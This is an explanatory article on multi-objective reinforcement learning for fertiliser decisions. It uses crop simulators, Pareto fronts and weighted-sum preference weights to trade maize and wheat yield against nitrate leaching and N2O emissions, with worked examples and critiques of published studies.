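# Multi-objective reinforcement learning for conflicting goals such as crop yield and emissions: Pareto fronts, scalarisation and preference weights

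## One field, several goals: the background

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains software agents to act step by step in pursuit of several goals at once. The goals usually conflict. Storing more water in a reservoir for summer irrigation raises the risk of a flood, and drawing more power from a wind farm wears the turbines out sooner. Nitrogen fertiliser raises the yield of a maize field but also pollutes water and air.

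Yield responds to nitrogen with diminishing returns, until adding more produces no extra grain. Palmero, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty*, fitted curves of this shape to field trials in eight states of the US Corn Belt, the main maize region of the Midwest. On average, yield peaked at 198 kg of nitrogen per hectare and profit at 180 kg. Profit peaks first because a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as a little over 5 kg of maize, so applying more loses money once the next kilogram adds less grain than that. Many farmers still exceed the recommended rate, as insurance against running short of nitrogen in a good year.

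Nitrogen that the crop does not take up can leave the field in several ways. Rain washes some of it out of the root zone as nitrate (nitrate leaching), and soil microbes turn some into nitrous oxide (N2O), a greenhouse gas roughly 300 times as strong as carbon dioxide over a century. Both losses tend to rise faster than the fertiliser rate. Hoben, Gehl and colleagues (2011), in *Nonlinear nitrous oxide (N2O) response to nitrogen fertilizer in on-farm corn crops*, tested six nitrogen rates on working maize fields in Michigan. At the two rates above the recommended 135 kg per hectare, N2O emissions were 43% and 115% higher than at the recommended rate. Shcherbak, Millar and Robertson (2014), in *Global metaanalysis of the nonlinear response of soil nitrous oxide (N2O) emissions*, pooled 78 studies and found faster-than-linear growth for synthetic fertilisers and for most crop types, although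 a few earlier trials had found a linear response. In the wheat and maize trial in *Optimal Fertilizer Application Reduced Nitrogen Leaching and Maintained High Yield*, leaching rose exponentially with the fertiliser rate, and losses were heavier in wet years.

Palmero and colleagues model nitrogen losses from leaching and N2O emissions as exponential functions of the nitrogen surplus, which is the nitrogen applied minus the nitrogen in the harvested grain. With their coefficients, increasing the surplus from zero to 100 kg per hectare raises expected leaching from about 12 to 22 kg of nitrogen per hectare, and the nitrogen lost as N2O from about 1.4 to 2.2 kg.

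How sharply the goals conflict depends on the nitrogen rate the farmer starts from. In the same Corn Belt trials, going from the yield-maximising rate to the profit-maximising rate reduced expected yield by between 11 and 68 kg of grain per hectare, less than half a per cent of the crop. *Ideal Nitrogen Fertilizer Rates in Corn Belt Have Been Climbing for Decades* (Roepke, 2025) describes an Iowa State University study that also counts the estimated cost of pollution, which gives a lower, "environmental" optimum. Cutting back to that rate would reduce yield by about 6% but nitrogen losses only slightly.

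### Learning with a single score

Ordinary reinforcement learning has one goal. An agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a score, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, compares the process to a child learning to walk without anyone showing it how.

The *state* is the situation the agent observes. In the simulated winter wheat field of *To Measure or Not* (2025), it consists of crop and weather features. Once a week the agent takes an *action*: it applies one of seven doses of nitrogen, from 0 to 60 kg per hectare in steps of 10. It also chooses which crop measurements to pay for. The *reward* is the number the agent receives in return. One unit of reward equals one kilogram of wheat, and each kilogram of nitrogen subtracts two units, roughly in line with market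 prices. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to every state either an action or a probability for each possible action.

The formal model behind this is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. The transition function represents chance, since the same dose in the same week can be followed by a dry spell or a storm.

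What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps after the first reward counts as 7.29. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. A growing season ends, so researchers can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards. Because weather varies, a policy's *value* is its expected return, the average over many seasons.

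The difficulty is delay. A dose in May shows up in the grain months later, after dozens of other decisions. Q-learning, a standard method, deals with this by keeping a running estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a small way towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state:

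Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose the estimate is 8.0, the step brings no reward, the best estimate for the next state is 8.6, γ is 1 and the learning rate α is 0.1. The new estimate is 8.06. Over many simulated seasons, these updates carry the value of the harvest back to the estimates for spring. The method relies on the return being a sum, so that it can be split into the reward from this step and the rewards from all later steps. Some ways of combining several goals destroy that property.

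Wu, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*, used a neural-network version of Q-learning and a second algorithm to make daily nitrogen decisions for simulated maize in Iowa and Florida. Their policies matched or beat the yields of earlier rules of thumb with less fertiliser. Later work, such as *Intelligent Agricultural Management Considering N2O Emission and Climate Variability with Uncertainties* (2024), added N2O to the problem. Arya and Lin (2025), in *Nonlinear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture*, treat a whole season as one decision and optimise profit, the value of the grain minus the cost of the nitrogen. That formula leaves out pollution unless it is given a price. *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement* (2026)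 notes that learning methods for farm management have mostly looked for a single best recommendation per environment.

### When the reward is a list

A *multi-objective* Markov decision process differs from an ordinary one only in its reward function, which returns a vector with one number for each objective. For example, the agent might receive (0.3, −0.05) in a week when the crop adds 0.3 tonnes of grain and the field emits 0.05 kg of N2O. Emissions are negative so that a larger number is better for both objectives. Returns and values are therefore vectors too.

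Giving each policy a vector of values instead of a single number removes the ranking on which ordinary reinforcement learning depends. With single numbers, one of any two policies has the higher value from a given starting point, or they tie. With vectors, the first policy may have the higher yield and the second the lower emissions, and the model alone doesn't determine which is better. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes this as a partial ordering, which only further information about priorities can complete.

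A small example makes the vocabulary concrete. The six policies below are invented, as are their season averages per hectare.

| Policy | Yield (t/ha) | N2O (kg/ha) | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 1.0 | none |
| B | 8.0 | 1.5 | none |
| C | 8.8 | 2.2 | none |
| D | 9.6 | 2.6 | none |
| E | 10.0 | 4.0 | none |
| F | 9.0 | 3.0 | D |

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. D grows more grain than F and emits less N2O, so D dominates F, and anyone who cares only about these two objectives has no reason to choose F. A farmer who fertilises well past the point where the yield curve flattens is in much the same position, because the extra fertiliser adds pollution but no grain. The outcomes of the five policies other than F form the *Pareto front*. Along the front, more grain always comes with more N2O. Moving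 from A to B adds two tonnes of grain and 0.5 kg of N2O, while moving from D to E adds only 0.4 tonnes of grain and 1.4 kg of N2O.

To pick a single policy from the front, someone has to supply a *utility function*, a formula that turns the vector into one number expressing what the decision-maker wants. Applying such a formula is called *scalarisation*. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, in which each objective has a *preference weight* that fixes how much one unit of it contributes. By convention the weights are positive and add up to 1, but only their ratio affects the choice. Here that ratio works as an *exchange rate*, the tonnes of grain someone would give up to avoid one kilogram of N2O. Writing it as λ, the score is

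u = yield − λ × N2O

At λ = 1, which corresponds to equal weights of 0.5, D scores highest at 7.0, ahead of C at 6.6 and B at 6.5. The best policy is E at λ = 0.2 and B at λ = 2. Equal weights do not mean that the two goals matter equally, because the effect of a weight depends on the units. If the designers measured N2O in grams and kept the weights equal, the emissions term would be a thousand times larger and A would score highest.

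### What counts as a solution

If a formula can always reduce the vector to a number, the vector may seem unnecessary. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has proposed that everything people mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal, which he calls the reward hypothesis. On this view, a designer should write down the combined reward at the start and use standard methods.

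Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object mainly to how engineers combine goals into a single reward in practice. An engineer guesses at some rewards and penalties, trains the agent, looks at its behaviour, then adjusts the numbers and retrains until the result seems acceptable. This process tries only a few of the possible combinations, so it may miss a much better policy. Hayes and colleagues cite research on controlling a clutch that had to engage both quickly and smoothly. A first study got acceptable results with one combined reward, and a later study that tried several utility functions found better policies.

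They also object to who decides. An engineer who sets the penalty for N2O settles, perhaps without noticing, a question that belongs to the farmer or a government. The combined score then hides the reasons for a choice. A farmer can learn very little from "D scores 0.4 more than C", but can dispute "D grows 0.8 tonnes more and emits 0.4 kg more". These objections make a decent case against fixing the formula before anyone has seen the options, though they don't refute the reward hypothesis as a claim about what is possible in principle.

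Keeping the objectives separate leaves open what an algorithm should deliver. An older line of work, which Roijers and colleagues call the *axiomatic* approach, assumes that the answer is the Pareto front. Much current research still makes this assumption. *PA2D-MORL* (2026), for example, defines dominance and then tries to approximate the whole front, training further policies to fill any gaps it finds. This approach is attractive because it assumes only that the user prefers more of each objective, other things being equal. But the front can be enormous in a realistic problem, and much of the computing may go into policies that no user would consider.

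Roijers and colleagues, and later Hayes and colleagues, argue for a *utility-based* approach, which begins with the people who will use the policy. The designers first learn what they can about the user's utility function and decide which types of policy are acceptable (a patient, for instance, might object to a treatment plan that picks medicines at random). They use this information to derive the set of policies they need before choosing an algorithm and a way for the user to select from the results.

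In the example, suppose the designers learn that the farmer's utility is a weighted sum with an exchange rate between 0.5 and 1.2 tonnes per kilogram. D is best over that whole range, so they need only one policy instead of five. If they know only that more is better, the same reasoning leads back to the full Pareto front, but the front now follows from a stated assumption. Starting from what is known about the user seems the stronger approach, though a wrong assumption can remove the policy the user would have picked. For example, C lies on the front but no weighted sum ranks it first, so wrongly assuming a weighted sum would exclude C even if the farmer preferred it.

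The choice of method depends partly on when the preferences become known. Sometimes the weights are available before training, say because a regulator has announced a fixed charge on N2O. If the utility function is a weighted sum, the problem then reduces to one with a single objective. The designers apply the weights to each week's reward vector, the weighted rewards add up to the weighted return, and any standard algorithm can find the one policy they need. If the utility function is not a weighted sum, the utilities of the weekly rewards no longer add up to the utility of the return, and special methods may be necessary even when the preferences are fully known.

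In other cases the weights are known only after training, or keep changing. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that has to buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily. Replanning every morning may take too long, so the operator computes in advance a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible price, and looks up the right one when the price is known. Farming could become similar. Palmero and colleagues discuss voluntary schemes in which farmers who cut their nitrogen use sell the avoided emissions as credits. If a rise in the credit price moved the exchange rate from 0.2 to 1, a farmer who already had the set of policies would switch from E to D without retraining.

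Often nobody can state the weights. The decision may belong to a council whose members disagree, or it may involve a harm that people are reluctant to price, such as a spoiled view. The algorithm then supplies the set, and people choose from it by looking at the outcomes. Roijers and colleagues think this suits people better because weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. The choice still reflects a utility function, but nobody has to state it. For example, a farmer who prefers D to E gives up 0.4 tonnes of grain to avoid 1.4 kg of N2O. If the preference is a weighted sum, the farmer values avoiding each kilogram of N2O at 0.29 tonnes of grain or more.

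## Turning yield, leaching and emissions into rewards

An agent may need thousands of seasons to learn a good policy, but a real field has only one or two a year. Researchers therefore train agents in crop simulators, which calculate a crop's daily growth for a given soil and weather. The reward can include only quantities that the simulator calculates or that researchers add, so the agent is not penalised for any other pollutant.

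### From crop model to training environment

DSSAT, the Decision Support System for Agrotechnology Transfer, is a crop simulator that agronomists have developed over more than three decades. Users normally enter the soil, the weather and a complete fertiliser plan, then run the program through to harvest. An agent has to decide as the season unfolds, so Gautron, Padrón and colleagues (2022), in *gym-DSSAT*, modified the program to pause after each simulated day, pass some of its variables to the agent and receive a dose of fertiliser before continuing. A simulated day takes about 2.6 milliseconds on a laptop, so a 156-day maize season takes about 0.4 seconds.

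The default task simulates a field in Florida where agronomists ran a maize experiment in 1982. Each day the agent can apply any dose from 0 to 200 kg of nitrogen per hectare. A random weather generator makes every season different, while the rest of the simulator is deterministic. The agent observes 12 variables, such as the growth stage, the leaf area and the day's rain, which Gautron and colleagues chose because a farmer could realistically measure or estimate them. It does not observe soil nitrate, although this strongly affects whether another dose will help. The problem is therefore *partially observable*, meaning that the agent sees only part of the state. One common remedy is a neural network with a memory, which can infer some of what is hidden from earlier observations.

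The problem of delay also applies to yield. A reward for grain that comes only at harvest is called *sparse*, so designers often add earlier signals, a practice called *reward shaping*.

Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis (2021), in *CropGym*, built a weekly environment for Dutch winter wheat in which the agent gets credit for grain as it forms. They also simulate an unfertilised crop in the same weather and subtract its growth:

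r = grain growth − grain growth without fertiliser − β × fertiliser

Suppose the wheat adds 400 kg of grain in a week, the unfertilised crop adds 250 kg and the agent applies 20 kg of fertiliser. The reward is 110 if β is 2, and −50 if β is 10. Without discounting, the weekly gains add up to the final yield, so rewarding them each week instead of at harvest doesn't change which policy is best. Subtracting the unfertilised crop's growth doesn't change the best policy either, since no policy can affect that growth, but it removes much of the reward that comes from simply having a good year. The reward for yield still comes late, because wheat forms grain only after flowering.

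The default reward in gym-DSSAT is the nitrogen the plants take up each day minus half the fertiliser applied. Plants start taking up nitrogen long before they produce grain, so rewarding uptake makes learning easier, but it also changes the goal. Over 1,000 simulated test seasons, the trained policy had a higher average return than the fertiliser schedule from the original experiment but produced 6% less grain.

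*Learning Long-Term Crop Management Strategies with CyclesGym* (Turchetta, Corinzia and colleagues, 2022) uses Cycles, a simulator that can follow a field for several years. The table compares CyclesGym with gym-DSSAT and with the version of CropGym in *To Measure or Not*, which uses the WOFOST crop model.

| Environment | Crop and place | Nitrogen decisions | Standard reward | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
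| gym-DSSAT | Maize, Florida | Daily, 0–200 kg/ha | Nitrogen uptake minus half the fertiliser | Calculates leaching but leaves it out of the reward; no N2O |
| CropGym with WOFOST | Winter wheat, Netherlands | Weekly, 0–60 kg/ha | Grain growth minus the costs of fertiliser, field trips and measurements | No leaching or N2O in the reward |
| CyclesGym | Maize and soybeans, Pennsylvania | Weekly, 0–150 kg/ha | Profit | Users can set limits on leaching and gas losses |

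*WOFOSTGym* (2025) is one of the newer environments and adds perennial crops, but researchers still use gym-DSSAT, as in *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection* (2026).

None of the three standard rewards directly measures pollution. CyclesGym provides a harmless example of how such an omission can affect an agent's behaviour. When the only cost of fertilising was the nitrogen itself, the agent fertilised more often than most farmers would, sometimes in very small doses. After Turchetta and colleagues added a fixed cost of $50 per hectare for each application, the trained policies fertilised less often.

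### Fertiliser applied is not nitrogen lost

The easiest way to discourage pollution is to penalise the agent for the fertiliser it applies, since every simulator records the dose. In CropGym, the multiplier β sets the size of this penalty. Overweg and colleagues estimate that a β of about 1 reflects prices alone, and they use 10 to represent environmental harm as well. The penalty is simple to check and deters the most excessive doses, but the dose can be a poor guide to how much nitrogen is lost through leaching and emissions.

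The gym-DSSAT test shows that the amount of nitrogen applied can be a poor proxy for leaching. The trained policy applied 83 kg of nitrogen per hectare on average, 28% less than the 116 kg in the experts' schedule, but leaching averaged 18.3 kg per hectare against 18.0 kg. Gautron and colleagues describe the trained policy's leaching as slightly lower, but their own table shows it was slightly higher. Leaching varied so much between seasons that the difference means little. A field with no fertiliser still lost 15.9 kg per hectare, so most of the leaching would have happened anyway and a smaller dose could do little to reduce it.

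The timing of fertiliser also matters. In *To Measure or Not*, every trained agent learned to apply the permitted maximum of 200 kg per hectare, but median yields ranged from 6.6 tonnes per hectare, when the penalty for measuring was prohibitively high, to 7.9 tonnes when there was no penalty. Applying the same 200 kg at random times over the season yielded only 0.65 tonnes. The fertiliser charge is identical in all these cases, though the failed crop must have left far more nitrogen in the soil, exposed to rain and microbes.

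### Adding N2O from field measurements

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Agricultural Fertilization and Irrigation Considering N2O Emissions*, wanted to penalise an agent for N2O emissions as well as leaching. They trained a separate emission model on field data and ran it alongside gym-DSSAT, which gives the agent no N2O figure. They write that DSSAT itself doesn't simulate N2O directly, but that is out of date. DSSAT's *Soil Module* lists components for nitrogen gas emissions, and its *Release Notes* (2026) record a new N2O output file in August 2023. They could also have used a simulator such as the one in University of New Hampshire's *The DNDC Model*, which predicts crop growth, leaching and N2O together.

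Their data consist of 919 samples taken at a research station in Michigan between 2012 and 2017. The model predicts the day's N2O from rain over the past two days, rain over the past seven days, air temperature and days since fertilisation. In the simulations, irrigation counts as rain.

Wang and colleagues trained two versions of their emissions model. The first gives a single estimate for each day and has an R² of 0.65 on test samples, which means that it accounts for 65% of the variation in emissions. An earlier model that used all 12 variables in the dataset reached 0.78, so restricting the inputs to those available in gym-DSSAT probably reduced accuracy somewhat. The second version gives a probability distribution, and its 95% intervals contained 93.7% of the test measurements, which is close to the target. However, wide intervals can contain most measurements without being informative,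 and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are wide, especially at the emission peaks. The test samples came from the same site as the training samples, so neither score measures how well the model would do elsewhere.

A bigger problem is that every sample came from ground that had received 170 kg of nitrogen per hectare. The data therefore reveal nothing about how N2O responds to the dose, which is what an agent choosing doses most needs to learn. Wang and colleagues filled the gap with an exponential curve from the Michigan trials by Hoben and colleagues:

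N2O at dose N = N2O at 170 kg × exp(0.0073 (N − 170))

For a dose of 220 kg, the exponent is 0.0073 × 50 = 0.365, and exp(0.365) is 1.44, so the model predicts 44% more N2O than at 170 kg. It predicts 20% less at 140 kg and 71% less with no fertiliser.

The curve is a reasonable stopgap, since it comes from maize fields in the same state. But the field that supplied the 919 samples received all its nitrogen at once, whereas the agent applies it in several smaller doses, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Such errors do more harm in training than in forecasting, because an agent searches for whatever raises its reward and can find doses and dates for which the model wrongly predicts low emissions.

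### Results with and without the N2O penalty

Each day, Wang and colleagues' agent chooses one of five nitrogen doses and one of five amounts of irrigation. Its reward goes up with the grain harvested and down with the nitrogen and water used and the resulting pollution. The team trained one policy with a penalty for leaching, one with a penalty for N2O and one with both, then ran each through the 2012 season.

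| Penalty | Yield (kg/ha) | Nitrogen applied (kg/ha) | Irrigation (L/m²) | Leaching (kg/ha) | N2O (kg/ha) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaching only | 11,190 | 140 | 310 | 0.0009 | 0.314 | 1,338 |
| N2O only | 10,549 | 140 | 270 | 0.21 | 0.223 | 1,267 |
| Both | 11,305 | 180 | 300 | 0.175 | 0.251 | 1,272 |

Adding the N2O penalty to the leaching penalty coincided with 20% less N2O and 1% more grain. With the N2O penalty alone, N2O was 29% lower and yield 6% lower than with the leaching penalty alone. The two single-penalty policies applied the same total dose of fertiliser, so the difference in emissions must come from when they fertilised and how they irrigated. Wang and colleagues conclude that their agents can reduce N2O without compromising yield.

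The total rewards in the last column cast doubt on that conclusion. The N2O penalty is 100 points per kilogram, so applying it to the leaching-only policy would take off 31 points and leave 1,307. That is more than either of the policies trained with the N2O penalty earned, even though they were trained to maximise the penalised reward and the leaching-only policy was not.

Training may have stopped too early. Another possible cause is the discount factor of 0.99 per day, which shrinks the value of a harvest 150 days away to 22%, so the agent does not maximise the undiscounted total. Wang and colleagues also list only one random seed and ran each policy through a single season, so the 20% reduction could be due as much to chance as to the penalty.

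Wang and colleagues next warmed the simulated climate by up to 3°C and compared the policy trained on 2012 weather with policies retrained for each level of warming. They ran 300 random seasons each time, many more than in their earlier experiments. Yields fell as temperatures rose. The retrained policies had slightly higher yields than the original policy and leached much less, while the original applied 149% more nitrogen and 341% more water. Unexpectedly, the retrained policies also emitted about 0.1 kg per hectare more N2O. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward, because an extra 0.1 kg of N2O lowers it by only 10 points, as much as 5 kg of fertiliser does, so reductions in other penalties easily outweigh it.

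They also cut rainfall by between 20% and 80%. With 80% less rain, the retrained policy quadrupled its irrigation and produced 120% more grain than the original policy. Its leaching stayed low. N2O emissions were slightly higher than under the original policy in the milder droughts, about equal with 60% less rain and lower with 80% less.

### One pollutant cannot stand in for another

Leaching requires surplus nitrate and enough water to carry it below the roots, whereas N2O emissions depend more on moist soil, available nitrogen and the timing of fertiliser. A policy that keeps water and nitrate in the root zone prevents leaching, but it also keeps both available to the microbes that produce N2O. In the 2012 runs, the policy with almost no leaching had the highest N2O emissions, and under warming the retrained policies reduced leaching but increased N2O emissions. The emission model is too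 rough to determine the size of this effect, but designers who care about both pollutants have good reason to give each its own entry in the reward vector.

The choice of year can also make a pollutant look unimportant. August and September 2012 were unusually dry in Michigan, and leaching was at most 0.21 kg per hectare under all three policies, compared with 16 to 18 kg in the Florida simulations. In such a dry season, a leaching penalty has little effect on the reward.

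Confusing units can distort the reward even when the measurements are right. Soil scientists often report N2O as N2O-N, which counts only the mass of the nitrogen in the gas. Nitrogen makes up 28 of the 44 units of mass in an N2O molecule, so 1 kg of N2O-N is equivalent to 44/28, or 1.57 kg, of N2O. Wang and colleagues trained their model on grams of N2O-N and report season totals in kilograms of N2O, without mentioning a conversion. If they did not convert, their penalty was 36% too small.

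An error of that size can change the choice of policy. With the invented menu and an exchange rate of 0.4 tonnes of grain per kilogram of N2O, D scores 9.6 − 0.4 × 2.6 = 8.56 and E scores 10.0 − 0.4 × 4.0 = 8.40, so D ranks higher. If someone enters the emissions as N2O-N but keeps the same rate, the emissions figures fall to 1.65 and 2.55 kg. E then scores 8.98 and D 8.94, so the farmer gets the more polluting policy. Nitrate needs even more care, since 1 kg of nitrate-nitrogen is 4.4 kg of nitrate.

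### Where the accounting stops

A simulation also covers a limited period and area, and the agent is not penalised for harm outside them. In gym-DSSAT, the season ends when the maize matures, so the results leave out any nitrate that washes out of the soil over the following winter.

In CyclesGym, Turchetta and colleagues trained one policy on single years and another on five-year periods, then tested both over five years. The single-year policy made a profit of $1,740 per hectare a year and the five-year policy made $2,030, although a policy trained and tested on single years had made $2,050. Nitrogen and crop residues carry over from one year to the next, but a single-year reward gives the agent no credit for the soil's condition at the end of the year.

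All three environments also cover only the field itself. They leave out the emissions from manufacturing fertiliser, which Overweg and colleagues mention as part of its climate impact, and any effects on other fields. If a region's farmers all moved from E to D, other fields might have to grow the missing grain, and the emissions there would offset some of the saving. A government setting policy for a region has to take this into account, though a farmer who has to meet a limit on a single field can reasonably ignore it.

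### More frequent measurement can move the front

The last design choice is how often the agent can observe the field and act. In *To Measure or Not*, a reading of leaf area or soil moisture costs as much as 5 kg of wheat, and a soil nitrogen test costs 20 kg. At these prices, the agent checked leaf area and soil moisture about five times each per season and almost never tested soil nitrogen. Its median yield was 7.5 tonnes per hectare, compared with 7.9 tonnes when measurements were free. The 7.5-tonne result is somewhat optimistic because the simulated readings are error-free and immediate, whereas a laboratory test takes time.

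Gleason, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of precision fertilizer management to reduce nitrogen pollution*, studied how measurement frequency affects the trade-off between profit and nitrogen losses. They simplified the nitrogen problem enough to solve it with dynamic programming, which computes the best decision for every state by working backwards from the end of the season. The resulting strategy sets the timing and size of each fertiliser dose based on the nitrogen and water in the soil and the weather forecast. It maximises expected profit minus a fine charged whenever nitrogen losses exceed a legal limit. By varying the fine, they traced a Pareto front between profit and the probability of exceeding the limit. They then repeated the calculation with different frequencies of soil sampling and fertiliser application. Higher frequencies shifted the front, so farmers could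 exceed the limit less often without losing profit.

The direction of this result is unsurprising if measurements and field trips cost nothing, because a strategy can always ignore extra readings and skip extra applications. A farmer benefits only if the gain exceeds the cost, and the published abstract gives no figure for either. Learned policies may also fail to achieve the gain. In CyclesGym, with the fixed cost of $50 per application, an agent that observed only the date and the nitrogen applied so far earned $1,970 per hectare, while one that also observed the crop, soil and weather earned $1,870.

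Even so, the result shows that the Pareto front from A to E describes only the best trade-offs available with one set of tools. If weekly soil tests made it possible to grow 9.6 tonnes of grain with 2.3 kg of N2O, the new policy would dominate D, and no change of preference weights could have produced it without the tests.

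## Weighted sums and the trade-offs they miss

Once designers have a reward vector, they need a way to combine its entries. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the weighted sum, or *linear scalarisation*, as the most common method. This method is simple and never picks a dominated policy, but it can miss some trade-offs on the Pareto front.

### Why designers start with a weighted sum

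A weighted sum turns a problem with several objectives back into an ordinary one, because weighting the season's totals gives the same result as adding up the weighted weekly rewards:

w · (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) = w · r₁ + γ(w · r₂) + γ²(w · r₃) + …

Here w is the list of weights, and w · r means multiplying each reward by its weight and adding the results. Suppose the reward vectors for two weeks are (0.3, −0.05) and (0.2, −0.15), in tonnes of grain and kilograms of N2O, and the exchange rate λ is 1. Without discounting, the weighted rewards are 0.25 and 0.05, which add up to 0.30. Adding the vectors first gives (0.5, −0.20), and weighting that total also gives 0.30. The agent can therefore treat 0.25 and 0.05 as ordinary rewards, and Q-learning works unchanged. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, say this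 makes the method so attractive.

Roijers and colleagues point out another benefit of weighted sums. An ordinary single-objective problem always has a best policy that is *deterministic*, meaning that it chooses actions without randomness, and *stationary*, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. (If the task has an end, the state has to include the date.) The same is true of a weighted sum with any choice of weights, so an algorithm can ignore more complicated policies.

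Positive weights also guarantee that a policy with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. Suppose policy π has the highest weighted sum, but policy π′ dominates it. Then π′ is at least as good as π on every objective and better on at least one. Because every weight is positive, π′ must have a higher weighted sum than π, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore, no policy dominates π.

The proof fails if a weight is zero. At λ = 0, a policy that yielded 10.0 tonnes of grain and emitted 5.0 kg of N2O would tie with E, and an algorithm might return that policy even though E dominates it.

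### The winner at each exchange rate

The invented menu has five policies on its front: A (6.0 tonnes of grain and 1.0 kg of N2O), B (8.0 and 1.5), C (8.8 and 2.2), D (9.6 and 2.6) and E (10.0 and 4.0). Each policy's score is yield − λ × N2O. D and E tie when 9.6 − 2.6λ = 10.0 − 4.0λ, so the best policy switches between them at λ = 0.4/1.4, or about 0.286. The other switching points can be calculated the same way.

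| Exchange rate λ (t of grain per kg of N2O) | Best policy | Yield (t/ha) | N2O (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.286 | E | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.286 to 1.455 | D | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.455 to 4 | B | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Above 4 | A | 6.0 | 1.0 |

C never has the highest score, although no other policy dominates it. It comes closest at λ = 1.455, where it scores 5.60 and B and D both score 5.82.

The reason is that C is a poor compromise between B and D. Going from B to C adds 0.8 tonnes of grain and 0.7 kg of N2O, or 1.14 tonnes per kilogram. Going from C to D adds another 0.8 tonnes but only 0.4 kg, or 2 tonnes per kilogram. Anyone who thinks the first step is worth the pollution will think the same of the second and continue to D, while anyone who doesn't will prefer B to C.

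On a graph with N2O on the horizontal axis and yield on the vertical axis, points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line with slope λ. Maximising the score means sliding this line upwards until it is about to pass the last policy. The policies that such lines can touch last form the upper edge of the *convex hull*, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. This edge runs straight from B to D, and at 2.2 kg of N2O it is at 9.02 tonnes, 0.22 tonnes above C. C therefore lies in a dent in the front, and no value of λ makes it the best policy. The other four policies form a *convex coverage set*, which contains a best policy for every choice of linear weights.

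A farmer could still have a good reason to want C. If a contract requires at least 8.5 tonnes per hectare and the farmer wants to meet it with the lowest emissions, B produces too little grain and D emits 0.4 kg more than C. C is then the best single policy, but an algorithm that uses only weighted sums would never return it.

### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced policies

When nobody knows the right weights in advance, designers often try a range of them. Suppose they raise the N2O weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 while lowering the yield weight from 1 to 0. E scores highest at the first three settings, D at the next three and B at the next two. A and B tie at 0.8, and A scores highest at 0.9 and 1, so the eleven training runs produce four different policies.

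The choice of units also affects the result. If the designers measured grain in kilograms instead of tonnes, E would have the highest weighted sum at the first ten settings and A at the last. They would never see B or D, even though the weights were just as evenly spaced.

Better units help, but the selected policy still changes in jumps. Raising λ from 1.5 to 3.9 has no effect, while raising it from 0.28 to 0.29 replaces E with D and cuts N2O by 35%. The slopes between neighbouring policies determine where the jumps occur, and designers don't know those slopes until they have found the policies. Better ways of choosing the weights can avoid many wasted runs, but they cannot make the weighted sum select C.

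### Mixing two policies

C's disadvantage matters less if the farmer can use more than one policy. On a farm with eleven similar fields of equal size, using D on seven (64%) and B on the other four produces an average of 9.02 tonnes per hectare at 2.2 kg of N2O. Using C everywhere produces only 8.8 tonnes with the same emissions. An even split between B and D matches C's yield and emits 2.05 kg. Any share of D between 50% and 64% beats C on both objectives, so C is no longer on the front if the farmer cares only about averages.

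The choice of policies to mix matters. Using E on 40% of the land and A on the rest also averages 2.2 kg of N2O but yields only 7.6 tonnes, much worse than C. Roijers and colleagues therefore advise mixing only neighbouring policies on the hull. With two objectives, two policies are enough to reach any point on the hull. More generally, Luo and Pappas prove that the number of deterministic policies needed is at most the number of objectives.

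An agent can achieve the same effect by randomising. With a *mixture policy*, it picks one deterministic policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. With a *stochastic policy*, it chooses between actions with fixed probabilities in some or all states.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the set of attainable outcomes is convex if stationary policies may be stochastic, which means that any point on a straight line between two attainable outcomes is attainable too. Every policy on the Pareto front is therefore optimal for some choice of weights, though one or more of the weights may have to be zero. For more than a decade, researchers had thought that the set of outcomes from stationary policies could have dents that weighted sums would miss. The proof applies to endless tasks with discounting and a finite number of states and actions.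 Qiu and colleagues established a similar result for tasks of fixed length, which are closer to a growing season, and showed that strictly positive weights are enough.

One way to understand the result is to count how often a policy takes each action in each state. Its expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies, so averaging the frequencies of two policies also averages their returns. A stochastic policy can always achieve the averaged frequencies by picking each action in a state in proportion to how often that action occurs there in the average.

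The attainable set is a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) describes this geometry for discounted tasks, and Luo and Pappas describe it for endless tasks judged by long-run average reward. In both cases, the corners correspond to deterministic policies. Luo and Pappas also show that moving along an edge from one corner to the next requires randomising in only one state.

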